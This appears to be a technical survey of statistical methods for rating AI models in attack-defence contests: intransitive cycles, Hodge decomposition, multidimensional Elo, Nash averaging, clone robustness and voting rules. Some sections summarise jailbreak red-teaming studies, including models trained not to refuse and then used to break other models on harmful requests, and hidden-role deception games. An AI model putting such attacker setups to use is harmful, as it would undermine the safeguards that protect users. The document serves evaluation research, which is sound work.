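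To create a cycle, one-sided effects also have to be large compared with the gaps between models. In the four-model example, P beats S by 3 to 1 in duels with a winner, S beats Q by 9 to 1, and P beats Q by 27 to 1. Suppose a pair effect tripled Q's odds of breaking S, raising its success rate from .50 to .75. S would then beat Q by only 3 to 1. The loop sum would be −1.10 instead of 0, but the order P, S, Q would still agree with every duel.

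The no-cycle result also holds without log-odds, as long as the success rate is an increasing function of α_i − δ_j, because the model with the larger α + δ still wins the duel. So pooling easy and hard scenarios can't create a cycle if difficulty affects every model equally.

### A complete cycle

In the simplest cycle, every cell is .50 except three:

| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
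| X | .50 | .75 | .50 |
| Y | .50 | .50 | .75 |
| Z | .75 | .50 | .50 |

X, Y and Z have equal averages as attackers and equal averages as defenders. The additive model and Bradley-Terry also rate them equally, so both predict even duels. But X's odds of breaking Y are 3 and Y's odds of breaking X are 1, so X wins their duels by 3 to 1. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same odds. Each margin is ln 3, so the loop sum is 3 ln 3, or about 3.30.

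Balduzzi and colleagues examined a real cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy version won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, giving the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version and the value version a 58% chance of beating Zen.

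### How a mix of scenarios can create a cycle

A cycle can arise without any model having an unexplained advantage over one opponent. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* notes that people can make cyclic choices when different qualities matter in different comparisons, and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) says cycles should be expected wherever several skills or strategies are involved.

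Suppose there are three scenarios, and on each one the stronger model always breaks the weaker one and never the reverse. The order of strength is X, Y, Z on the first scenario, Y, Z, X on the second and Z, X, Y on the third. Each scenario has a perfect ranking, but the combined results form a cycle: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three scenarios.

Strengths can change this much between scenarios. In the three-attacker rerun by Jain and colleagues, Gemini broke Opus in 13 of 20 battles on the scenario with a previous user's secret, while Opus broke Gemini once. On the paper-acceptance scenario, Opus broke Gemini in 11 of 20 battles and Gemini never broke Opus. Two models can't form a cycle, but a third with a different pattern of strengths could complete one. Separate rankings for each kind of scenario would then be more useful than one overall ranking.

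### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A method from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that studies flows on networks, splits the duel margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced it to ranking, and Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to contests between AI systems. Each model's rating is its average margin over all n models, counting a margin of zero against itself:

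r_i = (1/n) × Σ_j m_ij.

The ranking part of a duel is r_i − r_j, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. With the altered result between Q and S, the three models P, S and Q have ratings of 1.46, 0 and −1.46. The split looks like this:

| Duel | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against S | 1.10 | 1.46 | −0.37 |
| S against Q | 1.10 | 1.46 | −0.37 |
| P against Q | 3.30 | 2.93 | 0.37 |

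The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the margins, so the cyclic part can be reported as a share of the total. That share is 3% here and 100% in the complete cycle above. The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, since these three models have a clear order and no cycle. If the cyclic part is zero, one rating per model explains every duel exactly. A small cyclic part means only that the ratings are a little off.

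If some pairs haven't played, the split can have a third part, called harmonic. It contains inconsistencies around loops of four or more models that can't be broken into groups of three because some duels are missing.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, propose a single index:

(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the ranking part),

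where size is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole matrix. A value above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. The index is 0.31 for P, S and Q, and 3.69 for the complete cycle.

Luck inflates both measures. Eighteen models have 153 duel margins, but the ranking part contains only 17 independent differences between models. If all the models were equal and every margin were equally noisy, about 89% of the sum of squares would still be cyclic on average. The cyclic share should therefore appear next to the share expected from luck alone. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, the index settled close to its true value only after more than 1,000 games per pair, although it gave a rough indication much sooner.

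A large cyclic share also doesn't identify the models responsible. In a pool of eighteen, one odd result between two models affects 16 groups of three. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) therefore explains the cyclic part with the smallest possible set of cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the split between transitive and cyclic parts into the rating model and uses known traits of the competitors to explain some of the cyclic part.

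### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, uses the cyclic part to improve predictions. In its simplest form, each model has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. The log-odds that i beats j are

r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j).

If a and b are a model's coordinates on a map, the extra term depends on the angle between two models as seen from the centre. Three equally rated models spaced evenly around a circle beat one another in turn, and a circle with a radius of 1.13 reproduces the complete cycle above. (The extra term has the same form as the blade-chest model with one number per vector.)

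For the three Go programs, multidimensional Elo predicted the right favourite in every pairing. Its predicted win rates were 72%, 98% and 55%, and the actual rates were 70%, 100% and 60%. But three models have only one loop sum, which two extra numbers per model can always fit. The drop in total error from 0.85 to 0.35 across all eight Go programs in the data is more informative, although extra parameters would have improved that fit somewhat by absorbing noise.

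Multidimensional Elo predicts individual matchups better, but it still can't rank the three models in the complete cycle, because the ranking depends only on r, which is the same for all three.

### Transitive games that aren't additive

Even without a cycle, giving each model a single rating may rank the models differently from their head-to-head results. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows this with three players. Suppose the first beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. Head to head, the order is first, second, third. But Elo ranks the second player highest, because it wins 70% of its games overall and the first wins 55%.

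Elo's ranking is defensible here because the second player is the better choice against a randomly drawn opponent. The first player is better for anyone who wants to win more often than not against every opponent. In an additive contest, the same player is always the better choice for both goals.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength, u, and a consistency, v. When all the consistencies are positive, the log-odds that i beats j are

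v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j).

A consistent player more reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. Accounting for consistency ranks the three players correctly. If some players have negative consistency, the same kind of formula can describe cycles. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in a range of games and predicted their results from the rest. On average, their method predicted better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and it needed fewer numbers per player than multidimensional Elo. For two games made of random noise, adding parameters made the predictions worse.

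They also applied the method to 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the site Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II. Among pairs with more than 80 games, chess was fully transitive. StarCraft was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that Elo, multidimensional Elo and the strength-and-consistency method can all misplace players even in a game that has no cycles. In rare cases, a split based on the strength-and-consistency formula describes such a game entirely in terms of cycles. The methods are designed to match the size of every margin, but the correct order depends only on who beats whom.

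Their remedy is to compress the margins before fitting Elo ratings. With enough compression, a 55% win counts almost as much as a 95% win, and the ratings always preserve a transitive order. With real data, however, a tiny lead produced by luck also counts almost as much as a large one.

### What Elo still gets right

Hamilton and colleagues prove that even when results are cyclic, Elo still has exactly one set of ratings at which no rating is expected to change, as long as the schedule connects all the players. These are also the maximum-likelihood ratings, so Elo still gives the best fit possible with one number per player.

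But when the results aren't additive, those ratings depend on who plays whom. In the complete cycle, suppose organisers run duels between X and Y and between Y and Z, but skip Z against X. Each 3-to-1 result implies a gap of 191 Elo points, so X finishes 382 points above Z, even though Z would beat X three times out of four. Skipping X against Y would put Y first, and skipping Y against Z would put Z first. If every pair plays the same number of duels, the three models tie.

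A full, balanced round-robin avoids this problem. If that is too expensive, organisers can refit the ratings with different weights on the pairings and see whether the order changes.

### Where cycles are most likely

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at middling skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. Very weak players lose to nearly everyone and very strong ones beat nearly everyone, while in the middle many styles counter one another.

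They tested this on nine games with about 1,000 computer players each, including some that tried to lose. If a game gave one side an advantage, each pair played it once in each role. The players fell into groups whose members countered one another, and these groups were largest at middling skill. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same pattern in games that people played on Lichess.

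Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The strategies in the proof are artificial. Each player signals its identity through its opening moves, then wins or loses according to a prearranged list. A cycle can therefore exist in theory without affecting the results of a contest.

In Blotto, a game where players divide their forces between several battlefields, the groups instead kept growing as players improved. Attack-defence contests could plausibly resemble Blotto, since defenders may also have to guard several weak points at once, or they could resemble chess. If they resemble chess, organisers should look for cycles mainly in the middle of the table and can trust the top places more.

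### Cycles that come from luck

Closely matched models often appear to form a cycle when there isn't one. If three models are equal, each duel has two equally likely winners (ignoring ties), which gives eight possible sets of results. Two of the eight are cycles, so luck produces a cycle 25% of the time. Eighteen equal models form 816 groups of three, and about 204 of those would look cyclic.

The risk of an apparent cycle falls quickly as the true gaps in strength between models grow. Suppose each cell has 105 battles, success rates are near 10%, and the first of three models beats the second, and the second beats the third, by a true margin of 0.5 in log-odds. The chance of an apparent cycle is then about 3%.

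A classical test by Kendall and Smith counts the cyclic groups of three. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests that are considerably better at detecting real cycles, and used them to find intransitivity in real data where people hadn't noticed it. For a cross-play matrix, simulation is a simple alternative:

1. Fit the additive model to the real battles, including a difficulty term for each scenario.
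2. Choose one measure of inconsistency, such as the cyclic share or the largest loop sum divided by its standard error.
3. Use the fitted success rates to simulate a few thousand tables with the same number of battles in every cell.
4. Refit the model to each simulated table and calculate the same measure.

If fewer than 5% of the simulated tables are as inconsistent as the real one, additive strengths plus luck explain the results poorly. Noise tends to push the fitted strengths slightly too far apart, so a simple count of cycles can look a little more surprising than it should.

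Rejecting the additive model doesn't prove there is a cycle, as the example of P, S and Q shows. Proving a cycle requires all three margins to be clearly above zero. With 105 battles per cell and success rates near 10%, each model would have to beat the next by about 2.5 to 1. Anyone who found the cycle by searching through hundreds of groups should also confirm it with new battles.

### Evidence from language models

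Most evidence about cycles among language models comes from judging rather than attacking. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose the better of two answers, showing the answers in both orders. For four groups of three models, they counted how often the judge's preferences on a single instruction were intransitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three models were closely matched. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce.

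Part of the cause was position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of whether it comes first or second. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, this bias affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, some preferences were intransitive even on instructions where the order made no difference.

These inconsistencies mostly disappeared in the overall results. Among 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the average win rates, only departures from additivity. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a competitor, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Small departures like this still changed rankings based on a single opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever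 opponent was used.

Human votes show a similar failure of additivity without a cycle. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts, and those between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ.

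*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' preferences violated strong stochastic transitivity in every model and dataset tested, and that sampling noise couldn't explain the violations. But it studied how individual models chose among options, not how models performed against each other.

There is little evidence about cycles from attack-defence contests. In the matrix from Jain and colleagues, Opus beat both of its rivals in duels, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini tied. A cycle among three models would require each to lose a duel, so these results contain none. The ratio of 1.6 from the additive fit's single spare cell corresponds to a loop sum of 0.50, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 2.4. So even with 105 battles per cell, the data can't rule out a true cycle in which each model beats the next by about 2 to 1.

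## Should models be rated by a game's equilibrium instead of an average?

When attackers do well against different defenders, their averages depend on which defenders are in the pool. Equilibrium ratings reduce this dependence by weighting each opponent according to the results. This protects the ranking against duplicate models, but equilibrium ratings often tie the best models, give many results no weight, and can change abruptly when one matchup's result changes slightly. For most round-robins, they are therefore better as a check on the averages than as a replacement.

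### How a clone can change the order

A clone is a model whose results nearly duplicate another's, such as a minor update to it. Suppose attackers X and Y face defenders U and V, and then someone adds a clone of V:

| Attacker | Against U | Against V | Average | Average with a clone of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | .80 | .20 | .50 | .40 |
| Y | .30 | .60 | .45 | .50 |

The clone puts Y ahead, although it adds no information about either attacker. Fitting attack and defence strengths doesn't fix this, because in a complete table it gives the same order as averaging.

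If strengths were additive, the better attacker would be better against every defender, and adding a clone couldn't change the order. The order changes here because the pair-specific effects are very large, with an odds ratio of 56.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes their averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses their ranking.

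Clones can also make Elo's predictions less accurate without changing the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, a Bradley-Terry fit gives A about a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, Elo gives A only a 63% chance, because the many close matches against B have most of the weight in the fit.

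### Solving the table as a game

The proposed remedy treats the table as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One side picks an attacker, the other picks a defender, and the attacking side's payoff is the success rate for that matchup. Either side can choose at random, with any probabilities. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

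If the attacking side picks X with probability x, its success rates are

against U: .8x + .3(1 − x) = .3 + .5x

against V: .2x + .6(1 − x) = .6 − .4x.

The defending side will choose whichever defender has the lower rate, so the attacking side does best by making the two rates equal. Both are .467 when x = 1/3. The same calculation for the defending side gives U a probability of 4/9 and V a probability of 5/9. Both attackers then succeed at a rate of .467, which is the value of the game.

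If the pool includes a clone of V, the defending side can split V's 5/9 between the two copies. The game's value and both attackers' ratings stay the same.

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, rates each model by its expected result against the other side's equilibrium mix. In its agents-versus-agents version, both sides choose from the same list, and the payoff is the log-odds that one agent beats the other. This version would give each model one overall rating if applied to the margins of two-way duels. The agents-versus-tasks version, with attackers as the agents and defenders as the tasks, is closer to the example above and gives separate attack and defence ratings.

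They tried the second version on 20 players, one of them human, across 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best AI agents. They took this to suggest that the agents had seemed better than the human because the collection of games suited the agents.

When strengths are additive, each side plays only its strongest models at equilibrium. In the four-model example, the defending side always chooses P, and the attacking side chooses Q or S. The attack ratings are therefore the success rates against P, which are .10 for Q and S and .04 for P and R, and they rank the models correctly. The calculation needs every cell, though, so organisers have to run the self-matchups or estimate them.

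*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) reports solving the game in milliseconds, while estimating a single cell of the payoff table takes many simulator runs. *Game of Phones* (2026) applies the approach to language models playing phone scammers and scam-baiters. It builds the payoff table from simulated conversations and uses the equilibrium to judge how well the models choose their strategies.

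### Ties between the best models

X and Y both have a rating of .467, so an organiser can't tell from the ratings which is the better attacker. Such ties are unavoidable because the attacking side would stop using any attacker in the mix that did worse than another.

Marris and colleagues (2022) regard this grouping as an advantage because some strategies shouldn't be separated. That is reasonable for X and Y, since which is better depends on whether U or V matters more. It is less convincing when one model is better almost everywhere. For example, when Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 25 language models on eight agent tasks, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo because the equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first.

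The probabilities in the mix can't break the tie. Y isn't twice as good as X just because its probability is twice as high, and ranking by probability would lower X's rating if X improved against U. If X's success rate against U rose from .80 to .90, its probability would fall from .33 to .30, because the defending side would choose U less often.

### Opponents that count for nothing

Nash averaging still rates models outside the equilibrium mix, but results against them don't affect other models' ratings. When Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to eight agents on 54 Atari games, only four games had any weight. After they added a human and an agent that acted at random, four games again had weight, but only one was from the original four.

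Balduzzi and colleagues see an advantage in this, because easy tasks and weak agents can't bias the ratings. In an attack-defence contest, however, if one defender refuses every request and never loses, the defending side will always choose it and every attacker will be rated zero. Before solving the game, organisers would have to exclude defenders that fail a test of usefulness.

### Small errors can move the equilibrium

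In the three-model matrix from Jain and colleagues, both sides always choose Opus 4.6 at equilibrium. The game's value is therefore Opus's 14.3% success rate against itself, and each model's attack rating is its result against Opus.

If Opus had won 17 battles against itself instead of 15, the defending side would have switched entirely to GPT-5.4. The game's value would have risen only to 15.2%, but GPT-5.4's attack rating would have gone from 2.9% to 6.7%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's instead of far below it, even though neither model took part in those battles.

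The value is much more stable than the mix. If no cell is wrong by more than two percentage points, the value can't be either. But a tiny change in the data can change a model's rating a lot. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, such a change takes one model from joint first place to log-odds of −1.5, about an 18% chance of beating the leader.

One remedy is to penalise mixes that rely on a few models. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, prove that a suitable penalty gives a single equilibrium, and that this equilibrium moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoffs. However, such a penalty can give a model more total weight when it has clones, because spreading probability over copies reduces the penalty. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an older way of smoothing the equilibrium also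 removes its protection against clones.

The 2022 paper by Marris and colleagues offers another compromise, a setting that moves the ratings gradually from the uniform average to the equilibrium. Organisers could publish ratings at several values of this setting and see which comparisons change.

### When there are several equilibria

Suppose two attackers each break the best defender 10% of the time, but one breaks a weaker defender 75% of the time and the other 30%. The defending side always chooses the best defender, so the attacking side does equally well with any mix of its two attackers. Depending on the mix, the weaker defender's loss rate could be anything from 30% to 75%.

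Nash averaging chooses the equilibrium with maximum entropy, which means the most even one. Here that gives each attacker a probability of one half and the weaker defender a loss rate of 52.5%. This rule makes the ratings unique, but it lets clones change them again. If the first attacker has a clone, each of the three attackers gets a probability of one third, and the weaker defender's loss rate rises to 60%.

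*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) identifies this flaw in ordinary entropy and proposes "affinity entropy", which counts strategies with identical results as one. In this example, affinity entropy would keep an even split between the two original attackers, however many clones joined the pool.

### Likely opponents and optimal ones

An equilibrium rating assumes that opponents choose their strategies well, but many real attackers use whatever method they know. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their rating method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

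Someone who knows which opponents to expect can weight each one by how often it will appear. If 70% of targets will resemble U and 30% will resemble V, X should succeed 62% of the time and Y 39%. Adding clones of a model doesn't change these averages as long as the clones share the original's weight.

Weights can also correct for duplicates without any assumption about hostile opponents. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard Bradley-Terry fit used to learn human preferences can change substantially when the data include near-copies of answers. It proves that giving less weight to answers that resemble others makes the fit robust to these near-copies. In the example of X and Y, giving V and its clone half weight each restores the averages of .50 and .45. The organiser has to decide how similar two models must be to share a weight, but that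 decision is easy to publish and dispute.

A test on benchmarks suggests that weighting can work well. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding complete copies of benchmarks to a ranking of 354 models moved the models by an average of 5.9 places under uniform averaging, but by only 0.6 places under a method that weights benchmarks by density.

The equilibrium also assumes that each side can hide its choice. A company could hold its loss rate to .467 only by switching randomly between U and V, so that attackers couldn't tell which they were facing. If it deploys V alone, it should expect to face Y and lose 60% of the time.

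The same is true of attackers. Suppose a third attacker, Z, succeeds 45% of the time against both defenders. Its equilibrium rating is .45, lower than X's and Y's. But someone who has to commit to one attacker before the other side picks a defender should choose Z, because X might succeed only 20% of the time and Y only 30%.

### Games that aren't zero-sum

Amazon's tournaments rewarded attackers for diverse attacks and defenders for usefulness, so one side's gain wasn't always the other's loss. Such games can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and finding one can be very hard.

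Marris and colleagues (2022) replace Nash equilibria with correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a choice for every player from a known distribution, and no player can gain by departing from their recommended choice. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and in zero-sum games the resulting ratings can match those from Nash averaging.

In a zero-sum test on the 2018/19 Premier League, the method gave Leicester and Crystal Palace, two mid-table clubs, the same top rating as Manchester City and Chelsea because the four were part of a weak cycle. But each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so luck could easily have produced that cycle. Averages would have been less sensitive to a few surprising results.

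*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates strategies without having to choose one equilibrium. A strategy's deviation rating is the amount a player would gain by switching to it, which is zero or negative at an equilibrium. The algorithm makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go lower, and repeats this for the rest. Several equilibria may give these ratings, but the ratings themselves are unique, and adding clones of a strategy doesn't change them.

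They tested the method on LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks. Two players each chose a model, and a third got a higher payoff for choosing a task that separated the two models. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place, each with different strengths. Elo ratings were almost identical to those from uniform averaging.

They also used ratings to select strategies in two small games. Each population started with eight random strategies per player, and in every round they replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In the zero-sum game, both uniform averages and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium. In the other game, only deviation ratings did. This supports using deviation ratings to choose which models to develop further, although two games are a small test.

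Liu and colleagues tested protection against duplicates more directly, with 17 language models and 500 prompts. In their game, one player chooses the prompt and the other two each choose a model. To discourage self-matchups, the game penalizes one of these two for choosing the same model as the other. At first, most models had nearly the same rank under Elo and the equilibrium methods.

The researchers then added copies of prompts on which the leader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. It fell well down the Elo ranking with 250 extra prompts but stayed first under their equilibrium ratings even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place isn't good evidence that it was the best model. The comparison of methods is more reliable because every method used the same judgments.

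The Werewolf ratings in Game Arena come from a similar three-player game, with roles in place of prompts.

### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In a cross-play matrix, each defender could rank the attackers by their success rates against it. Voting needs no common scale, so results from very different scenarios can be combined. But the rankings don't record the size of each gap, so a lead of 80% to 30% counts the same as one of 51% to 50%.

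Some voting rules, including ranked pairs and the Schulze method, protect against cloned candidates but not cloned voters. For example, if voter U chooses X and voter V chooses Y, the result is a tie, and adding a clone of V gives Y a majority. Liu and colleagues consider this protection inadequate when anyone can submit prompts. Lanctot and colleagues argue that repeating a task is a useful way to give it more weight. Organisers who choose their own defenders can reasonably want that control, but in an open contest entrants could use it to gain influence by submitting copies.

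The voting method they favour, maximal lotteries, itself computes an equilibrium: a mix of candidates that no other candidate or mix would beat on average. If one candidate beats every other head to head, it gets all the probability. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation gives a full ranking. For the 25 language models, each of the first six rounds had a single winner, and GPT-4 won the first.

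They also tested voting rules for ranking human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using 31,049 games. Some rules predicted the finishing order in held-out games better than Elo did, but Borda did worse.

Maximal lotteries can be as unstable as other equilibria. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to both rivals, while Spanish-speaking voters' preferences form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, model 1 gets about half and model 3 gets nearly all the rest.

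The proposed remedy is to choose the mix of models that does best in its worst group of voters. On chatbot votes split by language, the ordinary method put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust method spread it over four models and achieved a higher minimum win rate. Organisers of an attack-defence contest could group results by kind of scenario, so that a small change in the proportions of scenarios wouldn't decide the winner.

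## Are good attackers also good defenders?

In pools that mix weak and strong models, better attackers usually defend better too, probably because general ability helps in both roles. The link looks weaker among models of similar ability, where differences in safety training matter more. Few studies have measured this link directly, and comparing plain averages can make a negative correlation look positive.

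### Attack, defence and exam scores

Panfilov and colleagues first posted the largest relevant study in May 2025. They trained 22 open-weight models not to refuse, so that all of them would attack. The 29 defenders were the original versions of those 22 models, plus seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers used four established jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each attacker-defender pair, the researchers kept the success rate of whichever method worked best.

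The researchers then compared success in each role with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. The paper reports this correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. They measured each defender by the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. That rate fell slowly as the defender's exam score rose, then quickly once the defender outscored the best attacker, which scored about 62% on the exam. The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83), but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models.

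These results link each skill to exam scores, not to the other skill, but they do limit how the two can be related. If attack has a correlation of a with exam scores and defence has a correlation of d, the correlation between attack and defence must lie between

a × d − √((1 − a²)(1 − d²)) and a × d + √((1 − a²)(1 − d²)).

If we treat the results as ordinary correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 (the square root of 0.83), the range is 0.61 to 1.00. Using 0.84 for attack lowers the bottom of the range to 0.54. The two results come from slightly different sets of models, so this is only a rough guide.

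The correlation probably also overstates the link. The four excluded Llama models had low exam scores but were exceptionally hard to break, so including them would weaken the correlation. The seven closed models, which were the most capable defenders and account for much of the steep part of the curve, never attacked.

Even the 22 open models weren't quite the same in both roles. Removing refusals changed their MMLU-Pro scores by at most four percentage points, but it lowered some scores on an instruction-following test by 18 points. Attackers are also scored on their average result, while defenders are scored on their worst, so a defender's score depends heavily on the strongest attackers in the pool. None of these attackers is close to the best models of late 2026.

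### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a line for each defender:

logit p = k × [logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(defender's exam score)] + b.

The part in square brackets is the capability gap. Their median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With that slope, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam has about four times the odds of success of one that scores 40% against the same defender.

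The formula seems to weight capability equally in both roles, but the data don't test this. Each fit covers a single defender, whose exam score is constant, so k measures only the effect of the attacker's capability. Any difference between how much capability helps attackers and how much it helps defenders ends up in b.

The intercept b is the log-odds of success for an attacker with the same exam score as the defender. It ranges from −4.15 for Llama-2-7B to 2.98 for Qwen-2.5-32B, or success rates of about 2% and 95%. Most defenders have a positive intercept, so the median line's intercept of −0.79 poorly predicts how often an equally capable attacker would succeed.

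Two models of nearly equal general ability can be very different defenders. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 40% and 41% on the exam, yet an equally capable attacker has 3.9 times the odds of breaking the newer model. For the 70-billion-parameter versions, which scored 58% and 59%, the ratio is 4.2. As a possible explanation, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B's training included practice against attacks.

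### Puzzle duels

*The Token Games*, a puzzle contest by Henniger and Poesia, tested 18 models on both writing and solving puzzles. In each of 918 duels, two models took turns writing puzzles for each other over 14 rounds. The proposer had to supply a correct solution to its own puzzle, and it won the round if the solver then failed. The proposer and solver are loosely like an attacker and a defender.

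The rank correlation between the two skills was 0.81. With 18 models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.93. These are some of the results:

| Model | Rounds won as proposer | Valid puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 12.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 9.5% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 69.5% |
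| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 20.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the correlation well, ranking 16th of 18 as a proposer and 15th as a solver. It won only 1.8% of its rounds as proposer but solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received, mostly because it is hard to propose a winning puzzle. Across all models, proposers won only 16.3% of rounds. Exceptions to the correlation include Qwen3.7 Max, which came fourth as a solver but tied for ninth as a proposer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came eighth as a solver but third as a proposer.

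The link is also weaker among the nine best solvers, which all solved more than 85% of valid puzzles. Their published rates give a rank correlation of only 0.43. Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a drop like this is common when a group varies less in ability.

The two versions of GPT-5.5 offer better evidence about causes, because they are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised its proposer win rate by 29 percentage points and its solving rate by 8. Its odds of success rose by similar factors in the two roles, 5.9 as proposer and 4.9 as solver. Claude Opus 4.7 also did better in both roles with more reasoning, but its gains were smaller.

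Part of the correlation comes from the rules. A proposer has to solve its own puzzle, and 28.2% of proposals failed because the proposer's solution was wrong, so a model that solves puzzles badly will also struggle as a proposer. Jailbreak attackers don't have to resist an attack, so attack and defense skills could be less closely linked there. Safety training may also stop models from attempting a jailbreak, whereas they have little reason to refuse to write a puzzle.

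### Hidden-role games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten models on each side of six hidden-role games. The minority side must hide its role, much as an attacker might, while the majority side tries to identify it. One model filled every seat on a team, and each pair of models swapped sides for half of its games.

A model's attacker and defender ratings in the same game differed by more than 100 Elo points in 37 of 60 cases, with a median difference of 190. Each rating came from only 27 games, so luck explains some of this. In an even contest, the difference between two such ratings would have a standard error of about 95 points, and about 18 of the 60 differences would exceed 100 points by luck alone.

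The rules explain another part, which He and colleagues measured by running games in which every player moved at random. In Chameleon, where one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to blend in, random play gave the minority side an advantage of about 200 points. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, random play was almost even.

Attacking and defending skill can be related even when each model's two ratings are far apart. If every model were rated exactly 200 points higher on the minority side, the correlation between the ratings would be perfect. Subtracting the random-play advantage can't change the correlation, because it removes the same amount from every model.

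Results from Resistance suggest a weaker link between the two skills, because the gap between majority and spy ratings varied so much between models. GPT-5-mini had the best majority rating, 1296, but an average spy rating of 1076. Qwen2.5-3B had the worst majority rating, 603, but a spy rating of 1050. In Undercover, where the minority receives a different word from everyone else, majority ratings ranged from 815 to 1521 and minority ratings only from 781 to 995, so models that were excellent at finding hidden opponents were not correspondingly good at hiding.

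Werewolf looks more like the puzzle duels, at least for the strongest model. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models and, in a related experiment, 96% as the villagers. When it played both sides, its werewolves won only 37% of games. That result alone could have made GPT-5-mini look like a weak werewolf, but it was facing unusually strong villagers.

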